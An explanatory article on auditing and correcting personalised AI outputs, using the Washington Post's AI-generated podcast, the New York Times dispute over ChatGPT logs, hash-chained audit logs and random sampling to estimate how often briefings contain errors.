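# How to audit and correct AI outputs that differ for every user

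## Why a newspaper correction does not fit an output only one person saw

A personalised output is text, audio or imagery that an AI system generates for a single user, based on that user's request, history or settings. Chatbot answers are the most familiar kind, but search engines now write summaries above their links, and some publishers generate a news briefing for each subscriber. Many of these outputs are ephemeral, meaning that the system shows them once and no lasting public copy remains. Auditing them means finding out how often and in what ways they are wrong, while correcting them means fixing whatever caused the error and putting things right with the people who may have believed it.

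Newspapers and broadcasters have established ways to acknowledge mistakes. A correction is a published statement of what was wrong and what is right. In a retraction, the publisher withdraws a whole item because it is no longer reliable. Both practices developed for articles and programmes that reached everybody in the same form. The Washington Post follows them for its journalism, but they barely fit a product it released in December 2025.

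### The Washington Post's personal podcast

The Washington Post launched "Your Personal Podcast" in its mobile app on 10 December 2025. According to Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners*, the software picks roughly four top stories for each registered user, based on what that person has read and listened to and which topics they follow. Two synthetic hosts then discuss each story for under two minutes. Users can change the topics, the pair of hosts and the length, and the episode updates through the day as news comes in. It plays only inside the app and, unlike ordinary podcasts, has no public feed.

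*Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (Chappell, 2025) reports how Bailey Kattleman, the Post's head of product and design, explained the production process to the American broadcaster NPR. A large language model (software that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text) turns a Post story into a short audio script, and a second language model vets the script for accuracy. The software then assembles the final script, and a synthetic voice reads it out. Kattleman's outline includes no step where an editor looks at the result.

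The company ran three rounds of tests before the release, and between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed, according to Tani's (2025) Semafor article *'Iterate through'*. Testers sorted scripts into publishable and not publishable and were told to fail a script when in doubt, so a failed script did not necessarily contain anything false. The reviewers' forecast is more damaging than these figures, because they doubted that further small changes to the prompt, the written instructions that steer the model, would improve matters much without adding risk. The product review team recommended release anyway, with a label warning of errors, and said it would work through the remaining problems with the newsroom.

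Staff found mistakes within 48 hours. Some were trivial, such as mispronunciations, but the software had also invented quotations, attributed others to the wrong person, and presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own position, as Tani (2025) reported in *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*. Karen Pensiero, the head of standards, told colleagues that the errors had been "frustrating for all of us". Another editor wrote that a serious newspaper would pull the tool immediately.

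The Washington Post defended its AI podcast by saying it was in beta, the stage at which a software maker lets people use an unfinished product to find its faults. In TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*, a spokesperson said that a product counts as launched only after it has proved a success with customers. This defence has some merit, since plenty of software improves that way and listeners could read the label. Before the release, Vineet Khosla, the Post's chief technology officer, had described the attitude behind this approach on The Rebooting, a podcast about the media business. He said that media people aim for perfection because print is permanent, whereas engineers experiment and do not regard a slight mistake as the end of the world.

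But an invented quotation also wrongs the person who supposedly said it, and that person never saw the beta label. The Post offered the beta podcast to every registered user of the app and planned to promote it with notifications. Kattleman told Digiday that the measures of success were return and engagement rates, which could be high even if the podcast misquoted people, although her team's internal quality scoring did include factual accuracy.

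The Post announced sweeping staff cuts on 4 February 2026, and sources conflict on whether its AI podcast survived them. *A Dismantling of the Washington Post* (2026), in Columbia Journalism Review, reported that the paper would suspend Post Reports, a podcast made by people. The trade newsletter Podnews, in *'Post Reports' cancelled amid massive layoffs*, had heard that the audio department was "all but eliminated". Museum of Failure's undated web page *Washington Post AI podcasts* says the restructuring ended the AI podcasts too, but gives no source. Two later items suggest otherwise. *Behind the AI in the Newsroom* (2026), a May interview with Khosla in MIT Sloan Management Review, was published with a description of the Post as still experimenting with personalised AI podcasts. In June, McQuarrie's *Your Personal Podcast Delivers News to Younger Audiences* (2026) listed the product as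 available, though mostly by restating launch coverage. The automated podcast probably outlived the human one, at least into the spring, but it is unclear whether it ever left beta or still runs.

When a Washington Post story contains an error, the paper issues a correction. In a statement to NPR, the Washington Post Guild, the union for the paper's staff, asked why staff should support technology "held to a different, lower standard". The app carried a note advising listeners to "verify information" against the source material, which left the checking to them. Neither Tani nor Chappell mentions a correction to any episode, and it is not obvious what one would have looked like.

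### How a newsroom corrects an error

A newspaper correction begins when somebody notices a mistake and reports it. The *Corrections Policy* of WNYC, a public radio station in New York, gives an email address for such reports. An editor checks the complaint against the published text and the reporter's sources. If the complaint holds up, the newsroom amends the text and attaches a statement about the error to the story, so that later readers get the correct version and learn that an earlier one was wrong. Many newspapers also list their corrections together in a column or on a web page, where readers who never reopen the article may still see them.

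A radio station can't amend a bulletin after it has aired. When a factual error affects the audience's understanding of an issue, WNYC airs a correction in the next newscast if it can, and otherwise at a similar time on a later day. The similar time makes sense because people tend to listen at the same time of day. So an ephemeral item can still be corrected, provided that many people heard the same thing and the broadcaster knows roughly when to reach them.

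Publishers retract an item when no amendment can fix it. In January 2012 the American radio programme This American Life broadcast Mike Daisey's account of visiting factories in China that made Apple products. Rob Schmitz, a reporter for a different programme, doubted the account and tracked down Daisey's interpreter, who contradicted much of it. In March the producers retracted the episode and spent a whole programme explaining what was false in it. They removed the audio from their website but left the transcript up for reference, under a notice.

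All of this takes four things for granted: a fixed text, a shared audience, a surviving copy and a known place for the notice.

An editor cannot correct an article that has no fixed text. Newsroom Robots, a podcast about AI in journalism, describes the traditional article as "a fixed container, written once and served the same way to everyone". Khosla would like to abandon that format. He told The Rebooting that it was silly to suppose one 800-word article could satisfy the curiosity of a hundred million people, and gave the war in Gaza as an example: a 20-year-old may need hours of background that an older reader picked up decades ago. His point about readers is hard to dispute, but abandoning the fixed article also removes the text to which a correction would be attached. An episode of the Post's podcast could change between breakfast and lunch, and a listener who heard the later version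 would have no reason to take it as a correction of the earlier one.

A shared audience makes errors easier to catch and correct. Schmitz caught the error because he had heard the same broadcast as everyone else. A publisher can also reach the people it misinformed, without knowing who they are, by addressing the whole audience again. When someone hears an invented quotation in an episode made only for her, there are no other listeners who could catch it, and the person misquoted will probably never find out.

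An error in an output that only one person received is also harder to prove. When a reader complains about a newspaper article, the editor can look at the same page. The Post's podcast played only in the app, so nobody outside the company could have a copy unless a listener recorded it, and a complaint might rest on one person's memory of what a synthetic voice said. Investigating such a complaint therefore requires an output record, which is stored evidence of what a user saw or heard and of what produced it.

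A correction notice for the podcast would be in the wrong place under the Post story from which the software made the script, even though that story is the closest thing the podcast has to a page. The story was accurate, its readers never encountered the error, and the listener may well have chosen audio to avoid reading it. Listeners can also miss a correction to the story itself. If the Post corrects an error in the story at noon, any script the software made from it that morning may have repeated the mistake, and the note will reach only those listeners who happen to open the story.

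### Why two users get different text

A publisher could partly restore the usefulness of a newspaper-style correction by making outputs differ less between users. How much it can reduce those differences depends on what causes them.

A language model writes its answer from everything that the operator places in front of it. That includes the user's request, and two people seldom ask for the same thing in the same words. It may include a memory of earlier conversations, and settings such as a preferred length or tone. In the Post's app the user's history also decides which stories go in. If an editor's list holds 40 stories and each listener gets four, there are 91,390 possible selections, before anybody picks a host or a length. (Tastes overlap, so the real number of different episodes would be far smaller than the possible one.)

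Many systems also search for documents and add them to the request before the model starts to write. If someone asks the same question an hour later, the search may return different pages, or an edited version of the same page.

Even with all of that held constant, the wording can vary, because most systems choose their words partly at random. At each step the model gives every candidate token (a word or a piece of one) a score $z_i$, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

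$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

It then draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *T* is the temperature, which the operator sets. With two candidates scored 2 and 1, the better one has a 73% chance of selection at *T* = 1 and an 88% chance at *T* = 0.5. As *T* approaches zero, the better candidate's chance approaches 100%, and at zero the software always takes the top candidate. Even if two runs had a 99% chance of agreeing at each step, they would have about a 2% chance of still agreeing after 400 steps, and once they differ, each run continues from its own words.

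Even at temperature zero, which in theory removes the randomness, a model often gives different answers to the same request. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the same open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

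The answers vary because of how servers do arithmetic. Computers round the numbers they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can alter the order of the additions. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, that small difference can change which one is chosen, so the text one user gets can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. He and colleagues rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 answers came out identical, though the system ran more slowly. Queens is part of New York City, so both birthplaces in this example are correct, and the experiment measured variation rather than error. Still, it means that an editor can't disprove a complaint by repeating the exact request on an ordinary server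 and getting an answer without the error.

The system also changes. A supplier may update a model without changing its name, or an operator may rewrite the prompt, and users may not be told about either. The Post promised to "iterate", which in effect meant making such changes while people were listening. An episode from the first morning and one from the following week could have come from different instructions, and an auditor who tested the later version would learn little about the earlier one.

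An operator can control some of this by keeping to one version of a model, setting the temperature to zero and saving the documents that the search returned. Probably the most important design choice is whether the system writes each story once and reuses the script, or writes it anew for every user. Kattleman's description of the Post's process would fit either. If the system reuses the script, an invented quotation reaches everyone who receives that story in the same words, and the publisher can find the script, fix it and look up who received it, much as it would with an article. If the system writes the story anew each time, the same mistake appears in many wordings, or variants, and a search for one may miss the rest.

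### A briefing service with 200,000 subscribers

Yahoo released a product very similar to the Post's in the same week, and a senior product figure at a rival news organisation told Tani that personalisation is among the features users request most. A made-up service is more convenient than a real one for working out what accountability would take, because its numbers are known. Suppose a publisher has 200,000 subscribers and sends each of them one news briefing a day, generated afresh for that subscriber from the publisher's own articles. That makes 200,000 outputs a day and six million in a 30-day month.

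Checking every briefing by hand before it goes out is not realistic. At WNYC, at least three journalists review every story. If reading one briefing against its sources took three minutes, checking each day's briefings once would take 10,000 hours, or 1,250 people working eight-hour shifts. Checking them three times would take 3,750 people. The Post's newsroom had about 800 staff before the February 2026 cuts, according to Podnews.

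Some errors will get through. Suppose an article correctly reports that the finance minister has not ruled out raising fuel tax, but one in 500 of the briefings sent to 200,000 subscribers gets this wrong. Then 400 subscribers receive a false statement. Some read that the minister will raise the tax, others that she already has, and a few see a quotation in which she announces it. A newspaper that had made the mistake could correct one sentence on a page that its readers could find again. Here the article is accurate and needs no correction, and the publisher does not know which 400 subscribers to write to. Running the system again for all 200,000 would not identify them, because it would produce new texts, and the error may well appear in other people's briefings.

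## Keeping a record of what each user was shown

If the publisher had kept a copy of every briefing, it could search them for the false statement about fuel tax and write to the 400 subscribers who received it. To work out why the software made the mistake, or to settle a complaint months later, it would also need to know what went into each briefing.

| What to store | In the fuel tax example | Why the publisher needs it |
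|---|---|---|
| The output | The whole briefing, including the false sentence | To establish what the subscriber read |
| The request | Her settings, or the question she typed | To tell a mistake from a correct answer to an odd question |
| The time | 07:02 on a given day | To compare the text with what was known at that moment |
| Model and prompt version | The supplier's name for the model, and the publisher's own instructions to it | To find other output from the same faulty version |
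| Retrieved sources | The article, as it stood when the software read it | To decide whether the article or the model was wrong |
| Personal data used | "Interested in motoring" | To explain why she got this story in this form |
| An identifier | A code that the publisher can trace to her account | To send her the correction |

The record should point to the exact version of each source, since a newsroom may edit an article several times a day. Ideally, it would also link each sentence of a briefing to the source sentence it came from. Sannuta Raghu, head of AI at the Indian news site Scroll, has been building a framework called the News Atom that could help. It labels the parts of a news story, sentence by sentence, with their origin and attribution, according to the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*.

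Personal data is the first thing a cautious lawyer would remove from the record, but a publisher can limit it to what the software gave the model. If the model received only the words "interested in motoring", the publisher needs to record those words, not the two years of reading history behind them.

### Why saving the settings is not enough

A publisher that stores only the settings may not be able to regenerate a briefing when somebody complains about it. He and colleagues found that the same request can produce different texts, and the supplier may have withdrawn the model by the time the complaint arrives.

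A correct briefing on the second attempt would also be very weak evidence against the complaint. Suppose the software makes the fuel tax error once in every 500 attempts. Rerunning the subscriber's request will give a correct briefing 99.8% of the time, even if she is telling the truth. A hundred reruns would have only an 18% chance of reproducing the error ($1 - 0.998^{100}$). Even if they did, the publisher would learn only that its software can make the error, not that it made it in her briefing.

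With He and colleagues' fix, a publisher that ran its own model and kept everything else unchanged could in principle regenerate a briefing exactly. But it would have to keep the request, the personal data and the sources, which can be more sensitive than the briefing. Not storing the briefing would therefore save only a few kilobytes and do almost nothing for users' privacy. The settings are still worth storing, because engineers need them to find the cause of an error.

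### How much to keep, and for how long

Storage is cheap. If each record takes up 10 KB, the briefing service adds 2 GB a day (200,000 × 10 KB), or 730 GB a year. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, a full year of records would cost about $15 a month. Audio needs far more room. An eight-minute episode at 64 kilobits a second is about 3.8 MB, so 200,000 of them would add 768 GB a day. A publisher could avoid most of that by storing only the script and the version of the synthetic voice instead of the audio, but it would lose the evidence of mispronunciations, which were among the faults the Post's staff noticed.

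Privacy is the main constraint on keeping these records. A year of them would hold 73 million briefings, and each subscriber's share would show what she wanted to know about each day. Someone who stole her records, or obtained them through a court, could learn a good deal about her politics, health and money. Chatbot records can be more sensitive still, since people type their troubles into them.

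A publisher can store less by keeping a fingerprint of each briefing instead of the text. The fingerprint is a short code that a hash function computes from text of any length. The same text always gives the same code, and changing even a comma gives a completely different one. If a subscriber later produces a copy of her briefing, the publisher can hash it and compare the result with the stored code. But nobody can read a fingerprint or search it for a false statement, so a publisher that kept only fingerprints could confirm a complaint but not find the other 399 people.

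Keeping a random sample has a similar drawback. A 1% sample would be enough to estimate how common an error is, but it would contain only about four of the 400 faulty briefings. A publisher that wants to tell everyone affected has to keep every output, at least for a while.

British broadcasters have worked under a rule of this kind for decades. Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, requires licensed broadcasters to record everything they broadcast and hand over the recordings on request. Television channels typically have to keep them for 60 days and radio stations for 42. A broadcaster that cannot produce a recording breaches its licence, regardless of what the programme contained. Viewers and listeners normally have 20 working days to complain to Ofcom, so the recording should still exist when a complaint arrives.

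It seems sensible to do the same for personalised output, by setting how long people have to complain and keeping the records somewhat longer. Sixty days may be too short, though. This American Life took 70 days to retract Mike Daisey's story, even though a large audience had heard it. Keeping briefings for 90 days would mean storing 18 million at any time, which would take 180 GB. A broadcaster's recording doesn't identify who was watching, so the British rule doesn't reduce the audience's privacy, and it doesn't show that keeping everything is harmless.

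### Making tampering visible

Records that could embarrass their owner need some protection from the owner. A common method is to chain the fingerprints together, so that each entry's code depends on the one before:

$$h_n = H(r_n \,\|\, h_{n-1})$$

Here $r_n$ is the nth record, *H* is the hash function, and the double bar means the software joins the record to the previous code before hashing. The codes in the following chain are invented and much shorter than real ones. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64-character codes.

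| Entry | Record | Previous code | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 07:00:01, subscriber 8841: "has not ruled out raising fuel tax" | START | 3f9a |
| 2 | 07:00:02, subscriber 1207: "will raise fuel tax" | 3f9a | b71c |
| 3 | 07:00:03, subscriber 5530: "may raise fuel tax" | b71c | 09de |

Suppose an employee changes entry 2 to "has not ruled out raising fuel tax". An auditor who recalculates the entry's code will no longer get b71c. The employee could replace that code too, but entry 3 contains the old code, and updating it would change entry 3's own code. To hide the edit, the employee would have to recalculate the code of every entry from entry 2 to the end of the log.

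Someone with full control of the log can quickly rewrite it and recalculate every code. Lodging the latest code with an outsider, say once a day, exposes this because the rewritten log no longer matches that code. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, suggest outside timestamping services for this purpose. They also say that recalculating the chain reveals whether anyone has cut the log short, but it only reveals entries missing from the middle. If the final entries are deleted, the remaining log still passes the check, and only the code held outside would reveal the deletion. No chain can detect an output that was never logged.

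Ojewale and colleagues propose chained logs as part of a larger audit trail that covers an AI system from its training data to its failures in use. Each entry has the same core fields: an event number, the time, the system, the person or program responsible, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, a space for details, and the two hashes. Human decisions go into the same chain as technical events. When somebody approves a release or waives a rule, the log records who did it, why and under what conditions. At the Washington Post, such a trail would have recorded the decision to release the podcast after most of its test scripts had failed.

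The trail's core fields don't include the output or the user. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators could use the trail to find out which model and instructions were live that day and who had approved them, but they would have to look elsewhere for what the chatbot told the customer. To protect privacy, the proposal allows the trail to hold only hashes and redacted summaries, with pointers to fuller logs under stricter access. The trail can therefore complement an output record but not replace it. The small software library Ojewale and colleagues built as a demonstration lacks encryption and access control, which a publisher would need before storing anything personal.

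### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help with spotting risks and monitoring the system in use, but Article 12 prescribes minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits (*EU AI Act*). Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*). The guide *Record keeping* gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system, under Article 26(6).

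None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

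An ordinary news briefing or search summary is not on the high-risk list, so its publisher will have no duty under these articles even then. A company that falls under them could probably comply without keeping the words a user saw, because the law requires a record of events that help trace how the system worked. The six-month minimum is still a useful reference point, at three times British television's usual 60 days.

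### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

Courts in New York have spent much of the past two years deciding how long an AI company must keep its users' conversations and who may read them. The New York Times sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Microsoft in December 2023 for training AI models on its articles without permission, and other publishers brought similar cases. In May 2024 they asked for logs of conversations related to their work, which could show whether ChatGPT had reproduced it.

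In January 2025 the publishers told the court that OpenAI was deleting some of these logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make the company preserve everything, but she asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May noted that OpenAI had still not said whether it would do so voluntarily. She directed the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if users had asked it to erase them or privacy laws might require it to.

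OpenAI had promised to remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. In OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said the demand "fundamentally conflicts" with the company's privacy commitments. The order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, or business customers with a zero-retention agreement, whose requests and answers OpenAI never stores. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations*.

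The two sides later agreed to end the duty as of 26 September 2025, and Wang approved the deal in October. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan give its terms in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. OpenAI would keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and would keep preserving data from listed accounts. Only a small legal and security team can open the old logs, and only to meet legal obligations. So many of that summer's chats still exist, but OpenAI could not use them to find people who had received a wrong answer.

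Meanwhile, the parties argued about how many conversations OpenAI should hand over. The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, then asked for 120 million, and settled for 20 million. Those 20 million were less than 0.05% of the conversations OpenAI had stored, Tobitt (2025) reported in *OpenAI ordered to share 20 million ChatGPT user logs with news publishers*. The sample came from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). It left out temporary and deleted chats, the law firm Anderson Kill noted. This may make it unrepresentative, since people who used a chatbot for something dubious have a reason to delete the conversation.

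In October OpenAI offered to search the 20 million conversations and produce only those related to the publishers' work. The publishers accused it of breaking an agreement to hand over the whole sample, and OpenAI replied that no such agreement existed. Wang ordered OpenAI to remove details that identified users and produce the whole sample.

OpenAI (2025) set out its privacy objections in a filing to Stein that December. Its de-identification process removed names, contact details and identifying numbers, but was not designed to remove private matters such as a user's finances or medical history, which can identify a person even without a name. OpenAI cited the internet company AOL's 2006 release of searches by 650,000 people without their names, from which two New York Times reporters identified one of them. It also pointed out that the Times had successfully resisted handing over its own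 staff's chat logs. The publishers themselves estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were directly relevant to their claims, or between 200 and 1,200 in a sample of 20 million.

Stein rejected the objections on 5 January 2026. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), he found that the smaller sample, the de-identification and a court order limiting the use of the data sufficiently protected users. OpenAI had cited an earlier case about wiretaps, but Stein noted that ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given the company their words. Conversations unrelated to the publishers' articles were also relevant, because OpenAI's defence depended partly on how people used ChatGPT in general. No legal authority required the court to choose the least intrusive method.

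OpenAI was surely right that deleting names doesn't make a conversation about somebody's illness any less private, but its offer to run the searches itself is harder to defend. Data Privacy + Security Insider says that when one party controls the search tool, the other may be unable to tell whether the results are complete. An auditor looking for errors would have the same problem, and it would be worse because the same error can be worded in many ways.

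The publishers soon alleged that OpenAI had let millions of logs be deleted and had replaced at least a million of the requested conversations with others, according to Hoodline's *Chicago Tribune Joins Big City Brawl Over OpenAI's Missing ChatGPT Logs* (2026). Fingerprints made when the conversations took place, with the latest code held by an outsider, could have settled the claim about substitution, at least for conversations without redactions. On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) adds that she put off deciding whether to penalise the company. Together the two orders cover 108 million conversations, close to the 120 million that OpenAI had resisted producing the previous summer.

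The publishers filed another motion for sanctions on 9 July, accusing OpenAI of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its logs and training data for the publishers' content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. The motion followed the questioning of an OpenAI employee under oath. The public version of that testimony is largely redacted, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" in AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). There appears to be no public ruling on the motion yet. OpenAI's timeline of the lawsuit, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, lists none through the end of October 2026, but the company might well omit a ruling against it.

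The dispute about search tools matters for correcting errors. OpenAI told the court that it compresses old conversations and stores them offline, where only a few details, such as the date, remain searchable. It began unpacking and de-identifying the 20 million in August 2025 and had not finished by 10 December. If that account is right, a company can hold a copy of every output and still take months to find a mistake. A publisher that wants to warn its readers within days needs to keep recent records searchable, with a protected link to each account. It can count errors with de-identified logs, but it needs the account link to tell users about the errors they were shown.

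### The case for keeping less

The strongest argument for short retention is that it doesn't depend on anyone's good behaviour. A thief cannot steal a deleted record, and a court cannot order its release. The 2025 preservation order overrode OpenAI's promises to its users, and companies responded by seeking zero-retention agreements, according to TechRepublic. The software developer Simon Willison expected paying customers to switch to suppliers whose retention policies the order could not override. People may also ask better and more honest questions when they expect the answers to be deleted.

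If neither the model supplier nor the publisher kept the outputs, most correction would be impossible, because nobody could establish who had received what. But only one of them needs a copy. The briefing service could use a model under a zero-retention agreement with the supplier and keep the output records itself. There would then be only one store of private data to protect, held by the organisation responsible for sending subscribers corrections.

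The publisher could then store the briefings separately from the names. One database would hold each briefing under a random code, and a second database, which fewer people could open, would match the codes to accounts. Staff could search the text for the fuel tax error without learning who had read it, and a second person would look up the accounts only to send a correction. If the service reuses one script per story, the first database can hold each script once, though the list of scripts sent to a subscriber would still reveal her interests.

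Engineers may need to read conversations to work out what went wrong, so restricting access can delay them. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, found that its privacy controls had slowed its diagnosis of several faults. Software can do some of the reading, as it did when OpenAI studied how people use ChatGPT with a million de-identified messages that no one on the research team was allowed to see.

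After, say, 90 days, the publisher could delete the text and the link to the account, keeping only a fingerprint and the version numbers. If the chain contains fingerprints instead of the briefings themselves, deleting the briefings doesn't break it. Before hashing each briefing, the software should add a random string to it and give the subscriber a copy of the string. The publisher should delete its own copy of the string when it deletes the text. Otherwise anyone who guessed what a briefing contained could hash the guess and check it. A subscriber who had saved her briefing and its string could still prove a year later what the briefing contained. But the publisher could no longer find anyone else who had received the same mistake, and a subscriber who had saved nothing would have to rely on her memory.

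## Sampling outputs to find out how many are wrong

A publisher that keeps output records can look up any briefing a subscriber complains about. But the records alone don't show how many of the day's 200,000 briefings are wrong, and complaints are a poor guide. Newspapers have relied on complaints for generations, yet most of their mistakes go unreported.

### Why complaints are not enough

In 2007 Scott Maier, a journalism professor at the University of Oregon, presented a study of how often ten American daily newspapers corrected their errors. His researchers collected 3,600 locally written news stories and sent each one to somebody named in it who had first-hand knowledge of the events. About 69% of these people replied, according to Slate, and they reported 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, about half of those they checked. The newspapers had published corrections for 23 of the 1,220,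 just under 2%. The best of the ten corrected 4.2% of its flawed stories.

Most people who spotted an error did not report it to the newspaper. Only 130 said they had, and their complaints produced four corrections. Maier wrote in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* that sources considered many of the errors too minor to correct. Some also thought a correction would do little good, or feared that the newspaper would retaliate.

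Maier counted something as an error if the source said it was one, and sources can be mistaken or have an interest in the story. For *Newspaper Errors*, Tillinghast (1982) asked reporters at two Californian newspapers about the errors that sources claimed to find in their stories. The reporters disputed 78% of the claims. They accepted 46% of those about plain facts, such as spellings and numbers, but only 5% of those about omissions, misquotation or emphasis. Reporters aren't neutral either. Maier's study of corrections covered only factual errors, and even if just 46% of his 1,220 stories contained one, the 23 corrections would cover only about 4% of those stories. Most of the errors were small, such as a wrong age or job title, so the study doesn't show that newspapers left 98% of their serious mistakes uncorrected.

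A briefing service will probably hear about even fewer of its errors, because most subscribers have only the briefing to rely on, whereas Maier's sources knew the facts from having been there.

The number of complaints also depends on how easy it is to complain. The New York Times printed about one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. Slate attributed the increase to the paper's invitations to report errors by email and on a free phone line. On the image-sharing site Pinterest, confirmed user reports correlated only weakly with how often people saw posts that broke the rules, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026).

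The computational journalist Jonathan Stray proposed that newsrooms check a random sample of their own stories instead. He calculated that a newsroom publishing 1,000 stories a month could estimate its monthly error rate to within about ten percentage points by checking two a day. (The margin is closer to twelve points if half the stories contain an error.) This estimate is rather imprecise, but it doesn't depend on anyone complaining.

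### How to run the audit

An auditor has to define an error narrowly enough that two people would usually agree on whether a briefing contains one. For the briefing service, an error could be any statement that contradicts, or is not supported by, the version of the source article that the software read. This definition would cover both "will raise fuel tax" and an invented quotation. It would exclude the journalists' own mistakes, which the newsroom's ordinary corrections should deal with.

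The definition also excludes misleading omissions, which are common in journalism. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports a survey in which sources said that essential information was missing from 28% of American stories and 35% of Swiss ones. Omissions are probably best counted separately, since graders will disagree about them more often. A single category makes the result hard to interpret, as with the Washington Post's pass/fail tests, in which testers failed a script whenever they were in doubt.

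Prevalence is the share of all outputs in a period that contain a given kind of error. Facebook (2019) uses the term for the share of views that go to content breaking its rules, and likens it to measuring how much of the air is nitrogen dioxide. Dobi and colleagues write the same idea as a formula:

$$\text{prevalence} = \frac{\sum_j C_j Y_j}{\sum_j C_j}$$

$C_j$ is the number of times people saw item *j*, and $Y_j$ is 1 if the item breaks the rules and 0 if it doesn't. Weighting by $C_j$ matters when a service reuses one script per story. Suppose it has 40 scripts and sends four to each of its 200,000 subscribers, making 800,000 deliveries. One false script is 2.5% of the scripts. If it is the lead story and goes to everyone, it makes up 25% of deliveries, but if only 2,000 people receive it, it makes up 0.25%. When the software writes every briefing separately, each one counts once and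 prevalence is the share of briefings that are wrong.

A company can make the same mistakes look common or rare by choosing which total to divide them by. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one in ten of the posts that the company removed from Facebook and Instagram should have stayed up. Those wrongful removals were less than one in 1,000 of all posts.

The auditor then numbers every briefing sent that day and has a computer pick, say, 1,500 at random. The first 1,500 would be easier to collect, but they would all have gone to early risers and would not show any fault an engineer introduced at lunchtime.

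Graders compare each briefing with the saved articles. They shouldn't know which version of the model wrote it, whether software has flagged it or what another grader decided, because any of these could influence their judgement. The people who run the system shouldn't know which outputs the auditor will check, either. Newswatch's *New revelation* reports that Maier's researchers waited to post questionnaires until they had collected all the stories they needed from a newspaper, so that reporters would not find out and take extra care. At three minutes each, 1,500 briefings would take 75 hours to grade, compared with 10,000 hours for the whole day's output.

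Suppose the graders find 45 wrong briefings. The estimated prevalence is 45/1,500, or 3.0%, which would mean about 6,000 people a day. Another random 1,500 would probably have contained a slightly different number of errors, so the auditor should also report an interval. The Wilson interval works well when errors are rare:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

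Here $\hat p$ is the share of the sample found wrong (0.03), *n* is the sample size (1,500), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 2.2% to 4.0%, or between 4,500 and 8,000 people a day. If the auditor drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The width of the interval depends on how many briefings the graders check and hardly at all on how many the service sends, so a service with 20 million subscribers would get nearly the same precision by checking 1,500 briefings. Halving the width would take roughly four times as many checks, or 300 hours of grading.

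A sample of this size can miss a particular error altogether. The fuel tax error affects one in 500 briefings, so there is a 5% chance that 1,500 random briefings would contain no example of it.

### When the sample contains no errors

If a share *p* of briefings are wrong, the chance that *n* random briefings are all correct is $(1-p)^n$. The highest error rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean sample is therefore:

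$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If graders check 3,000 briefings and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/3,000, or 0.1%, by what statisticians call the rule of three. At that rate, the briefing service would send wrong briefings to 200 people a day, or 6,000 briefings a month. A publisher could truthfully announce "no errors in 3,000 checks," but it should add that as many as 200 people a day may still get a wrong briefing.

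To bring the limit down to 20 people a day, graders would need to check 30,000 briefings without finding an error, which would take 1,500 hours. Some rare errors, such as naming the wrong man as a murder suspect, are serious enough to justify looking for them, but purely random sampling is a very inefficient way to find them.

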